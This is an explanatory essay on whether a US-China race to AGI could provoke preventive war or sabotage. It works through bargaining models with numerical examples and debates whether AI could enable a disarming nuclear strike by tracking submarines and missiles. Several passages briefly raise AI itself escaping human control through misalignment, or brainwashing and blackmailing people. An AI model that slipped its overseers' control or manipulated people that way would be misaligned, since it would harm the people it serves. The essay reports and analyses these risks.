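# Preventive war and sabotage in the race to artificial general intelligence

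## The argument that a race to AGI could start a war

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of cognitive tasks. The United States and China are the countries closest to building it. Some scholars of international relations and of AI think that the first state to have AGI could permanently dominate the rest. A rival that believed this might attack or sabotage the leading state's project rather than wait until it was too weak to try. A race that each side entered for its own security could therefore lead to war between two nuclear powers. The argument combines an old idea, that states sometimes fight because they expect to be weaker later, with a newer and more doubtful one about what advanced AI will be able to do.

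### Terms

Writers define AGI differently. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that can do most economically useful cognitive work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), sets a stricter standard, under which an AGI would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also differ. Negele and colleagues think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. The 2,778 AI experts surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave even odds that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have shortened since then, and Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here.

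Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual account is that AGI might lead to it quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over part of AI engineering and each generation helps to build a successor that is better at it. The loop could also take in the design of AI chips and the factories that make them. Rendall and colleagues think the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on may be an early stage of this process. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, who think that without an agreement to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". At that rate, ten times the ordinary one, a six-month lead would be equivalent to a five-year lead today. Sceptics reply that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes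 an economy.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. A country could have the best AI in the world and still be far from having such a lead.

The argument about AGI concerns preventive attack, which is force or sabotage that a state uses now because it expects to be weaker later. The rival acts on a forecast of the balance of power, whether or not anyone is threatening it today. Preventive war is the large-scale form. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 was a preventive attack. Iraq had no bomb and was not about to strike, but the Israeli government expected to face a nuclear-armed Iraq if it waited. A pre-emptive attack is force that a state uses because it believes the enemy is about to strike. The standard example is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed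 in Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked. Peacetime competition uses no force. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

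### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A lead in AGI would shift power between states sharply and durably.
2. The leader could not credibly promise to restrain itself afterwards.
3. Rivals would see the shift coming.
4. An attack could halt the leader's project, or delay it.
5. To a rival, attacking would look less bad than waiting.

Therefore a state that races for a decisive lead invites attack.

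Each premise has critics. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, disputes the first, holding that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable. This objection is serious, but it weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a government decides whether to attack based on its own beliefs about where power is heading. The political scientist Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that even if a disarming first strike with AGI's help is a technical fantasy, fear that a rival is close to one could motivate preventive action. The argument therefore requires only that the rival believe the first premise,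 and even a proof that AGI would change little would prevent an attack only if it persuaded the rival's leaders.

The argument needs its second premise because war is costly, and two states that foresee a costly war should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. The leader might promise, for example, to go ahead with AGI but never use it to subordinate anyone. A commitment problem arises when a deal that would suit both sides fails because nobody could hold one of them to it once that side was stronger. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments, which would weaken the premise. That help would have to arrive before the leader had pulled away.

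Secrecy could prevent an attack by keeping a rival unaware of the threat, but it could also alarm a government that cannot see what its rival is doing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and CNAS allows that AGI may emerge without any single, observable moment. Sarah Kreps, in the 2025 collection, argues that the main danger is a long period of such ambiguity, in which each side guesses at the other's capabilities and intentions and may guess wrong. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, disagrees, arguing that the pace already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, which becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. Their dispute matters to the third premise because it leaves open whether knowing more about a rival's project would calm a government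 or give it a deadline for acting.

Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks would work. A state could strike data centres instead, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. Officials with no experience of superintelligence are also likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which lowers the risk of war for now.

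The fifth premise, however, requires only that a leader expect an attack to go less badly than subordination. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war, as a sign that governments might take such a gamble to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

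An AI race could also lead to war in ways that don't depend on any of the five premises. It could leave leaders less time to make decisions in a crisis, tempt a weaker state to automate its nuclear launch decisions, or worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Even if the premises hold, it does not follow that a state ought to stop racing. Some worry that a country that holds back gives the lead to a rival, who may then use it just as the first premise describes. Leading the Future, an American political action committee backed by the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*.

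Both worries rest on the first premise. The larger and more lasting the advantage from AGI, the more a state stands to lose by coming second, and the more reason its rival has to attack if that state seems likely to come first. Anyone who cites a decisive advantage as the reason to race must, to be consistent, accept that it also gives rivals a reason for preventive war. The two dangers have to be compared by likelihood and severity. Rendall and colleagues add a third danger, that the winner of a hurried race might lose control of its AI.

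### Where the idea came from

The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom connected it with rivalry between states in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage and what might follow if it did. Rendall and colleagues cite the book for two claims that make up much of the argument. The first is that a state that reached superintelligence first could take over the world. The second is that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage.

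For about a decade this was a concern mainly of philosophers and AI researchers. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded from it that the free world must win the race to AGI. His essay series *Situational Awareness* has a chapter titled "The free world must prevail". Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. By comparing the program to the one that built the first atomic bombs, the commission treated AGI as a technology that decides wars.

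Critics responded quickly, with Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman arguing in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals deter any bid for AI dominance by being ready to sabotage it, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied within weeks that mutual sabotage probably would not work. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, wrote a working paper that year on the risk of preventive attack, and the collection containing Mueller's paper followed in September.

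By August 2026, the idea was appearing in practical policy advice. CNAS recommended that American officials use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how Washington might intervene to block a Chinese AGI project. It also advised them to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China got it first.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The American government says that it is ahead and intends to stay ahead. In a March 2026 framework, the White House told Congress that state laws must not conflict with a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance". In September President Donald Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Earlier, in May, he had postponed an executive order on voluntary checks of new models, explaining, as Ferguson records, "we're leading China. We're leading everybody". The order he signed on June 2 was weaker. Under it, the government asks some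 companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so an American official who speaks of SI may not mean superintelligence as defined above. The White House said in September that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's own English statement still used "AI", as the extracts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

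Americans claim a lead over China, but its size is harder to establish. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on November 20 that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, from the second tier of Nvidia's range. Chinese customers had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own chip industry, in which he thought it was "probably many years behind". Bessent represents one of the two competitors, and his estimate about chips does not establish how far Chinese models trail American ones. He also said that attackers were already using Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported.

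China may not be running the same race. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Xi's speech at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November is consistent with these assessments. He called the digital economy and AI "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged wider use of AI in industry, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). If these assessments are right, the United States is for now the state that invites attack in the argument, and China is the state that would have to decide whether to wait. A Chinese breakthrough would reverse these roles.

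The two governments have meanwhile begun to talk about AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed the subject and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The first dialogue took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue, with another exchange due in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

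Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. After the summit, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. These steps mostly address accidents and misread signals. They could make a rival less likely to become alarmed by mistake, but the announced terms do not limit how capable an AI either country may build, or how fast, so they leave the commitment problem unsolved. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology had "some bad elements" and that his government would oppose "any form of robust regulation". In September, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he had explained his reluctance to add new guardrails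 by saying that he wanted to preserve American leadership.

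## Why an expected loss of power can make attack rational

### The puzzle of costly war

Fighting is costly, so both sides in a war would have done better to agree on its outcome beforehand. The political scientist James Fearon called this the central puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Saying that a government attacked because it expected to gain doesn't solve the puzzle, since its enemy also expected the war to be costly and could have offered a deal.

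Fearon gives the example of two players who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or either can go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each player ($50 minus $20). Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, a state that would win with probability p will accept any share larger than p minus its own cost of fighting, and its enemy will concede any share smaller than p plus the enemy's cost. The range of possible deals therefore widens as the cost of war rises.

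Fearon finds two good explanations of why rational states might still miss such a deal. The first is that they may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, for example, Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than Russia thought. Russia would have had no reason to believe a bare announcement of this, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. A government with a secret AI capability could face the same difficulty, since demonstrating it might help a rival copy or counter it.

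His other explanation is the commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that this problem also underlies disputes over a prize that two states cannot share, as AGI may seem to be, since only one of them can be first. Even then, a deal is possible. The states could draw lots, with the same odds that each would have in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. The deal fails because the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

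### How a shift in power undermines a deal

Suppose one state is growing stronger while another expects to fall behind. The rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer generous terms, now and for the future. But once power has shifted, it could demand more, and no court or police force could stop it. The declining state can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its chances are better.

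In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, and it can do so even if it expects no invasion. This can happen even when the two states judge each other's strength and motives correctly, because both know that a rising state with no wish for conquest would still be tempted to use its new leverage. Fearon also points out that the declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give way, its rival would gain no leverage from growing stronger, and there would be no need to fight now.

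Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but nobody could have held it to that promise once its army was stronger. Fearon claims only that this made Germany much readier to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself. The political scientist Jack Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, goes further and says he can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself.

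In Powell's model, a rising state can hand over everything in dispute now, but it can credibly promise for the future only what it will not be able to take back by force. If together these are worth less to the declining state than a war now, no credible offer will prevent the war. This happens when power shifts within one bargaining period by more than the bargaining surplus, the value the two states save by not fighting. The shift must therefore be rapid as well as large, because the rising state can compensate its rival for a slow shift as it happens.

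Many states have declined without attacking anyone. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Levy 1987) proposes that the strength of the motive depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, and how likely it thinks a later war is. Levy's 2011 paper adds that leaders are readier to attack if they expect the shift to be permanent, or if the rival is about to cross a threshold that would abruptly make it stronger, such as acquiring its first nuclear weapon. They are less ready if they can find allies or build up their own arms instead. The motive should also be stronger when there are two leading powers rather than several, partly because a declining state then has fewer potential allies.

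An intelligence explosion in one of two leading countries would meet most of these conditions. The other country's loss of power would be fast and possibly permanent, and would leave it little time for any response but attack. But a rival close behind could try to catch up instead, which is what governments now prefer.

### A worked example

A simple version of Fearon's model shows how the size of the shift and the cost of war work together. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. The declining state would win a war with probability p if it fought now, and with probability p−Δ from the next period on. The winner takes the whole benefit for good. War costs the declining state c, once. A benefit in the next period counts for only δ times as much as the same benefit today. The declining state attacks if

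p/(1−δ) − c > 1 + δ · max{0, (p−Δ)/(1−δ) − c}

The left side is the value of war now. A benefit of 1 in every period, discounted at δ, adds up to 1/(1−δ). The declining state wins all of this with probability p, and it gives up c to fight.

The right side is the most the declining state could get from peace. The 1 is the whole of today's benefit, which the rising state would hand over if it had to. The other term is what the declining state can count on getting from the next period onward, discounted by δ. By then the rising state will concede only enough to make peace as good as war at the new odds, which is worth (p−Δ)/(1−δ) − c. If that value is below zero, the declining state would rather submit than fight, and the rising state can leave it with nothing, so the formula takes the larger of that value and zero.

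These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real countries. Let p be 0.5, δ 0.9 and c 0.5. All future benefits together are then worth 10, and a war now is worth 5 − 0.5, or 4.5. If power does not shift, peace could be worth as much as 5.05, and there is no reason to attack. Each 0.01 fall in the declining state's chance of winning lowers the value of peace by 0.09, so it attacks once Δ passes about 0.06. Fearon's formula, which he writes in terms of the rising state's odds, gives the same threshold. A state whose chance of winning was about to drop from 50 to 43 per cent would therefore attack if its losses from war were this small.

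As the cost of war, c, increases, the threshold rises only slowly at first. The declining state attacks once Δ passes about 0.08 when c is 2, and about 0.09 when c is 3. Once c reaches 4, no shift is large enough to make it attack. War is then worth only 5 − 4, or 1, and the rising state can match that by giving up the benefit for a single period, so even a state that expected to lose everything afterwards would do no better by attacking. Powell's version of the model, in which war destroys a fraction of the prize, has a similar ceiling. If two evenly matched and very patient states expect fighting to destroy a third or more of what they are disputing, no shift in power makes war worthwhile.

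This is the best reason to doubt that the United States and China would fight a full-scale war over AGI. A nuclear exchange would surely cost more than a third of what either side could hope to win. But the model rules out war only if leaders expect the cost to be that high. A government that expected its enemy to back down after a limited attack would estimate c to be much lower. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon discusses the role nuclear weapons would play.

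Speed matters as much as Powell's argument suggests. Suppose, with c back at 0.5, that the declining state's odds will fall by 0.3 in total. It attacks if the fall comes in one period, but never attacks if the fall comes in ten steps of 0.03, because at each step the rising state can offer enough to make waiting worthwhile (a share of 0.72 is enough in the first period). A lead in ordinary technology built up over ten years might therefore pass peacefully, where the same lead gained in a few months would not.

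A state that starts out stronger also has reason to attack over a smaller expected loss of power. With p at 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, a shift of about 0.02 is enough, and the cost of war would have to reach 8 to rule out an attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms, but think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The effect of starting strength may help explain this difference, since the first country to build AGI would already be in a strong position when it fought to keep the second from catching up.

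### Limited sabotage

A state that would never start a war might still try to disable a few data centres or corrupt a training run. The calculation is then different, because the attacker hopes that there will be no war at all. It attacks if

sL > k + eC

Here s is the chance that the sabotage works and L is the loss that success would avert, so sL is the expected gain. The operation has a direct cost k and a chance e of escalating into a war, whose cost is C. Levy lists much the same considerations for a limited strike on a rival about to cross a military threshold: how likely the strike is to work, how the rival would respond and at what cost, and how soon it could rebuild.

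Again only for illustration, let s be 0.3, L 4, k 0.1 and C 50. The cost of war, C, is five times the value of all the benefits in the earlier example, since a nuclear war would destroy far more than the states were disputing. The expected gain from sabotage, sL, is 1.2. Subtracting the direct cost, k, leaves 1.1, and dividing by C gives 0.022, so sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of escalation is below about 2 per cent. The table varies one number at a time and keeps k at 0.1.

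| Case | s | L | C | Highest tolerable chance of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 4 | 50 | 2.2% |
| Sabotage is twice as likely to work | 0.6 | 4 | 50 | 4.6% |
| Success only delays the rival | 0.3 | 1 | 50 | 0.4% |
| The attacker expects to lose everything | 0.3 | 10 | 50 | 5.8% |
| Escalation would stay limited | 0.3 | 4 | 10 | 11% |

Sabotage can thus be rational where war is not, but only within narrow limits. No government can tell a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war from a 6 per cent chance, so the decision would rest on a guess. An attacker may also have to repeat the operation, and ten operations, each with a 2 per cent chance of escalation, carry a combined chance of about 18 per cent. Levy notes that if a rival can rebuild within a few years, the benefits of a strike may be too brief to justify the risk.

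### Visible and hidden build-ups

In Fearon's model, power shifts by itself, but a state usually chooses whether to build the weapons or technology that will make it stronger. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that this choice changes the result. If a rival can see the build-up and would attack to stop it, the threat of attack deters the rising state from starting, and peace lasts. If the rival cannot see it, the rising state may be tempted to finish in secret and present the new balance of power as an accomplished fact. Because the rival knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

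Neither state can then act predictably. If the rising state never built anything, the declining state would have no reason to attack, but without the threat of attack, the rising state would build. As a result, the declining state sometimes attacks a country that was building nothing. Debs and Monteiro call such a war "mistaken" and think the Iraq War of 2003 was one.

When the losses from war are small, a rather weak suspicion is enough to make attack rational. With the earlier numbers, suppose that the two states now share the benefit equally, an arrangement worth 5 to the declining state if it continues, and that a secret build-up would cut that state's chance of winning a war by 0.3 in the next period. Waiting is worth only 1.85 if the rival is building, while an attack is worth 4.5 either way. The declining state should attack if it thinks the chance that the rival is building is above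 16 per cent. If the losses from war are 2 instead of 0.5, the threshold rises to 44 per cent.

Besides uncertainty, war can result from a rival's preference for waiting before it attacks. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a nuclear programme that advances partly by luck while another state watches it through imperfect intelligence. Without an agreement, the watching state attacks once success seems imminent, and it may be right or wrong about how far the programme has come. The builder goes ahead despite this risk because an early start brings no punishment, it might finish before the attack, and a finished weapon would bring concessions. The deterrence that Debs and Monteiro describe is missing here because it needs a rival that would strike at the first sign of building.

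Historical evidence gives this some support. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe found that the chance of a preventive attack in peacetime was about 6 per cent when intelligence estimates put a nuclear programme less than four years from success, and 1.9 per cent when they put it further away. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the estimate was under four years, but even then they usually did not attack.

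Bas and Coe also conclude, surprisingly, that better monitoring can encourage proliferation. A government that can see how little progress a programme has made will feel safe waiting, which gives the builder a better chance to finish before anyone reacts. Policies that delay a programme can backfire too. The finding about monitoring complicates the dispute between Kreps and Brundage over whether a more transparent race would be safer, because better information could prevent mistaken attacks but also make it easier for a rival to finish.

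Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, observes that satellites can reveal the size of an AGI project's data centre but not which algorithms are running inside it. Spies could fill part of the gap. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank analysis of superintelligence, predicts that the United States will lack the security to stop China from tracking technical developments inside American projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, expresses more doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. These judgments are compatible, because China could know a good deal about how an American model works and still not know whether its successor would be dangerous.

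The political scientist William Spaniel thinks Debs and Monteiro neglect the possibility of buying off the rising state. Its rival could offer what the rising state would expect to receive after arming. The costlier the weapons are to build, the smaller this bribe has to be, and inspections help by closing off the cheapest places to build them. Debs and Monteiro reply that inspections are valuable mainly for the information they provide. Spaniel's solution looks harder to apply to AGI than to nuclear weapons. A bribe large enough to replace a decisive advantage would have to include nearly everything the two states could divide. A country would also forgo profits by giving up advanced AI, whereas it saves money by giving up a bomb.

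### Where AGI strains the assumptions

Fearon explicitly treats each state as a single rational actor. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise models the race as a series of interactions between two primary actors, the United States and China. But companies are building the most advanced AI, and a government that promised restraint would have to hold both those companies and its own successors to the promise. Powell shows that rivalry between factions inside a country can produce a war that two unified states would have avoided.

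Domestic politics can also discourage an attack. Levy notes that elected leaders face the political damage from a war now but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. In the model, this means a lower δ. If δ is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, war is worth only 0.5 and the declining state never attacks. A fast AI race would weaken this restraint, because the leader who chose to wait might still be in office when the loss arrived. Levy also cites evidence that people take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, whereas Fearon assumes that leaders dislike gambling or are indifferent to it.

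The model also assumes that war is decisive, so the winner gets its way permanently. An attack on an AGI project might destroy buildings and chips but leave alive the people who understood the work. The attacker would then have delayed its rival but made it hostile and better guarded, and would face the same choice again. The assumption fits AGI poorly if a project depends mostly on knowledge, and less poorly if it depends on machines that take years to replace.

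A further assumption is that the benefit stays the same size. AGI could greatly enlarge it, so even a smaller share might be worth waiting for. Suppose that the declining state's odds fall by 0.3, c is 0.5, and AGI triples the benefit from the next period on, unless an attack prevents it. Waiting could then be worth as much as 5.95, against 4.5 for war, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. But this holds only if the state keeps enough power to claim a share. If its chance of winning a later war falls to zero, it can expect none of the larger benefit unless the winner is generous. Delaney similarly argues that a rival's superintelligence would be quite attractive if its owner could guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone.

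Of the model's assumptions, the least realistic for AGI is that both sides know p, Δ and when power will shift. A first nuclear test is a recognisable event, but according to the RAND essay, AI development has no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack. Nobody, including the people building the system, can measure Δ in advance. Delaney thinks it more likely than not that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage, while a commenter on his essay, who had also studied the question, put the chance below 10 per cent. Governments could disagree just as widely. If both thought the shift would be small, the rival would have little reason to attack. The danger is that a leading state that expects modest gains from AGI will offer modest concessions, and a rival that expects to lose everything will find them worthless.

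## Whether an AGI lead would be decisive

### Routes from AGI to dominance

How much power would shift to the first country with AGI depends on what that country could do with it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists four capabilities that the technology's advocates expect it to provide:

- military and cyber weapons against which other states could not protect themselves
- defences that would make the country invulnerable, even to a large nuclear attack
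- economic growth explosive enough to transform the distribution of power
- tools for controlling information that could manipulate a rival's political system.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by the Modern War Institute, write that the only country with superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". But the Aztecs could not strike back at Spain, whereas the United States and China could each destroy the other's cities.

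Jacob Stokes, in the CNAS report, proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the two countries. Three correspond to Mueller's list: economic growth, influence over information, and new military capabilities. He adds large-scale misalignment, in which people lose control of the AI, and the political effects of the other four. On his account, a country could therefore build AGI first and end up weaker. Stokes also points out that AGI yields power only if it can carry out specific valuable tasks cost-effectively compared with the alternatives.

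AGI might make the economy grow very fast. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), cites a model by the research group Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years if AGI needs only 2,500 times as much computing as the largest training runs so far. A country that captured most of this growth could outspend all its rivals, but it would still have to build the weapons. Fearon notes in his chapter of the 2025 collection that this would take thousands of decisions by people who want different things. He suspects that the greatest military benefit would go to whichever country used AGI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that doing so would depend more on the country's government and society than on its AI.

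Control of information is harder to assess. Fearon concedes that nobody could do much against an AI that could persuade large majorities to support whatever its owner wanted. He considers this fanciful and expects more distrust and division instead. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and thinks people who suspected AGI propaganda would probably resist harder. These are judgements about people, and they could be wrong if an AI were much more persuasive than any human.

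The more intelligent side does not always win on the battlefield. Weisiger argues that armies learn to avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 relied on a successful deception, but it was also a gamble that could have ended with the German army cut off and encircled. An AGI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. New weapons also provoke countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones by investing in jamming and netting. Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders once more than one state had it, because attackers crossing open ground would be exposed to better sensors and guns. As an exception, he allows that a state might gain a large advantage for a short time if it alone could clear its own networks of intruders while disabling its enemy's communications.

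A short-lived advantage could be enough to defeat a country without nuclear weapons. But a nuclear-armed state that was losing could still threaten its enemy's cities. A lead over such a state would be decisive only if it removed that threat, or if AGI made possible the mass persuasion that Fearon finds fanciful.

### The case that AGI could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe three ways an attacker could eliminate this ability. It could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop any retaliation.

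*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) reports Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligent AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more detailed case that does not require superintelligence. It argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable by automating most of the engineering and administrative work that goes into military hardware.

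Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, the search would cover tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. But Pimpale notes that under some conditions a moving submarine leaves a surface wake that satellite radar can detect, even at night or through cloud. In clear weather, satellites that send out pulses of light could find stationary submarines down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The radar satellites could also track the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles.

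In a longer version of the argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale thinks a surprise attack would be most feasible in peacetime, when the missile trucks would be in their garrisons and only a handful of submarines would be at sea. Missiles from submarines near the rival's coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while the rival's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a response. AI-assisted hacking could delay them further or make them doubt the warning, though Pimpale thinks it is unlikely to disable warning systems outright. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to consider an attack.

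Missile defence would have to intercept whatever survived. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of a hit, and Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If each interceptor succeeded or failed independently, firing six at each of 200 warheads (1,200 in all) would give only a 19 per cent chance of stopping them all, while firing thirteen at each (2,600 in all) would raise the chance to over 99 per cent. Pimpale thinks AI could make thousands of ground-based interceptors affordable, along with about 100,000 in orbit, where most would be out of range at any given moment.

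Until now, building a missile has been cheaper than building the means to stop it. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, and AI reverses the ratio by cutting the interceptor's cost to $100,000. That would be a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts only a tenfold reduction by the mid-2030s, which would make the two costs equal.

Even a tenfold reduction in costs looks difficult on Pimpale's own evidence. At the two rocket companies he examines, research, development and administration account for 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of this work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale sees room for savings there too, because a device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost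 only a few thousand. A country whose economy AGI had multiplied might not need a favourable cost ratio, because it could afford to spend several dollars for each one its rival spent.

Faster research could also overtake the defender's plans. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first deployment.

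### Fearon's reply

Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence reliable. He first objects to assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could, no defence would be adequate, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing to build AGI would also make little sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. He finds it more useful to ask what AGI could not do.

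A disarming strike would need thousands of sensors, missiles and people to perform as intended, all at once and without a realistic test. AGI might improve the simulations, but there would be no record of real attacks to check its forecasts against. The main weakness of the interceptor calculation above is its assumption that failures are independent. A single software flaw, or a decoy that fooled every sensor, could make all the interceptors miss, however many there were. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept without question an AI system's report that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

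The target could also make the attacker's task harder by deploying many decoys or leaving some of its choices to chance. If a general picks among several plans by tossing coins in private, no AGI can anticipate the result before the order goes out, because it lacks the necessary information. But randomness would not hide a missile truck from a satellite that could follow it continuously, since the attacker would not need to predict where the truck was going.

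Fearon recommends separating command systems more rigorously from outside networks (air-gapping). Strong encryption and printed tables of random codes could protect the remaining radio links. A successful attack on the communications would have only temporary effects, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon offers no defense against an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, but he is not sure that nuclear weapons would then be among a country's five biggest problems.

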